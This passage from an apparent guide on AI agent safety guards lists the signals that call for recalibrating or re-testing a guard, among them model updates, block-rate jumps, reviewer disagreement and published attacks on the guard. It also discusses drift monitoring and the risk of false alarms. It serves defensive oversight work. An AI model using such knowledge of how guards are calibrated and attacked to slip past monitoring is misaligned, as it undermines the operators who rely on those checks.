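- **A new model.** An update to the agent changes which actions it proposes, and an update to the guard changes what its scores mean. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when new versions of a guard ship or when models become riskier.
- **New work.** The agent gets a new tool, a new group of users or access to more sensitive data.
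- **A jump in blocks or reviews.** A guard that normally blocks 0.5% of actions should block about 50 in 10,000, and chance alone would rarely take that above 65. One agent retrying the same command can inflate the count, so the team should count sessions too.
- **A change in reviewers' answers.** If they start refusing many actions from the bottom of the review band, the guard is probably also allowing dangerous actions just below it.
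- **More misses in an audit** than the cap permits.
- **A published attack** that works on this guard or a similar one.
- **A change in costs or policy.** Keeping snapshots makes a wrongly allowed deletion cheaper, and a new rule about shared servers changes which actions count as dangerous.

Software can watch for some of these. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes an agent that updates a measure of drift after every tool call. When an alarm goes off, the agent stops, tries a safer tool or asks a person.

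Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A team that runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of at least one within a year. A team can also make the opposite mistake and keep checking until a result looks good enough to relax the threshold. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method whose guarantee holds however often the team checks the results. The method can be very cautious. With a 5% error budget, it found a usable threshold on only one of eight question-answering benchmarks and declined to answer on the other seven. A guard that behaved this way would send every action to review until the team had labelled enough new ones. This would soon overwhelm the reviewers of a busy agent, so a team should collect labels for a new model or tool before it goes live.
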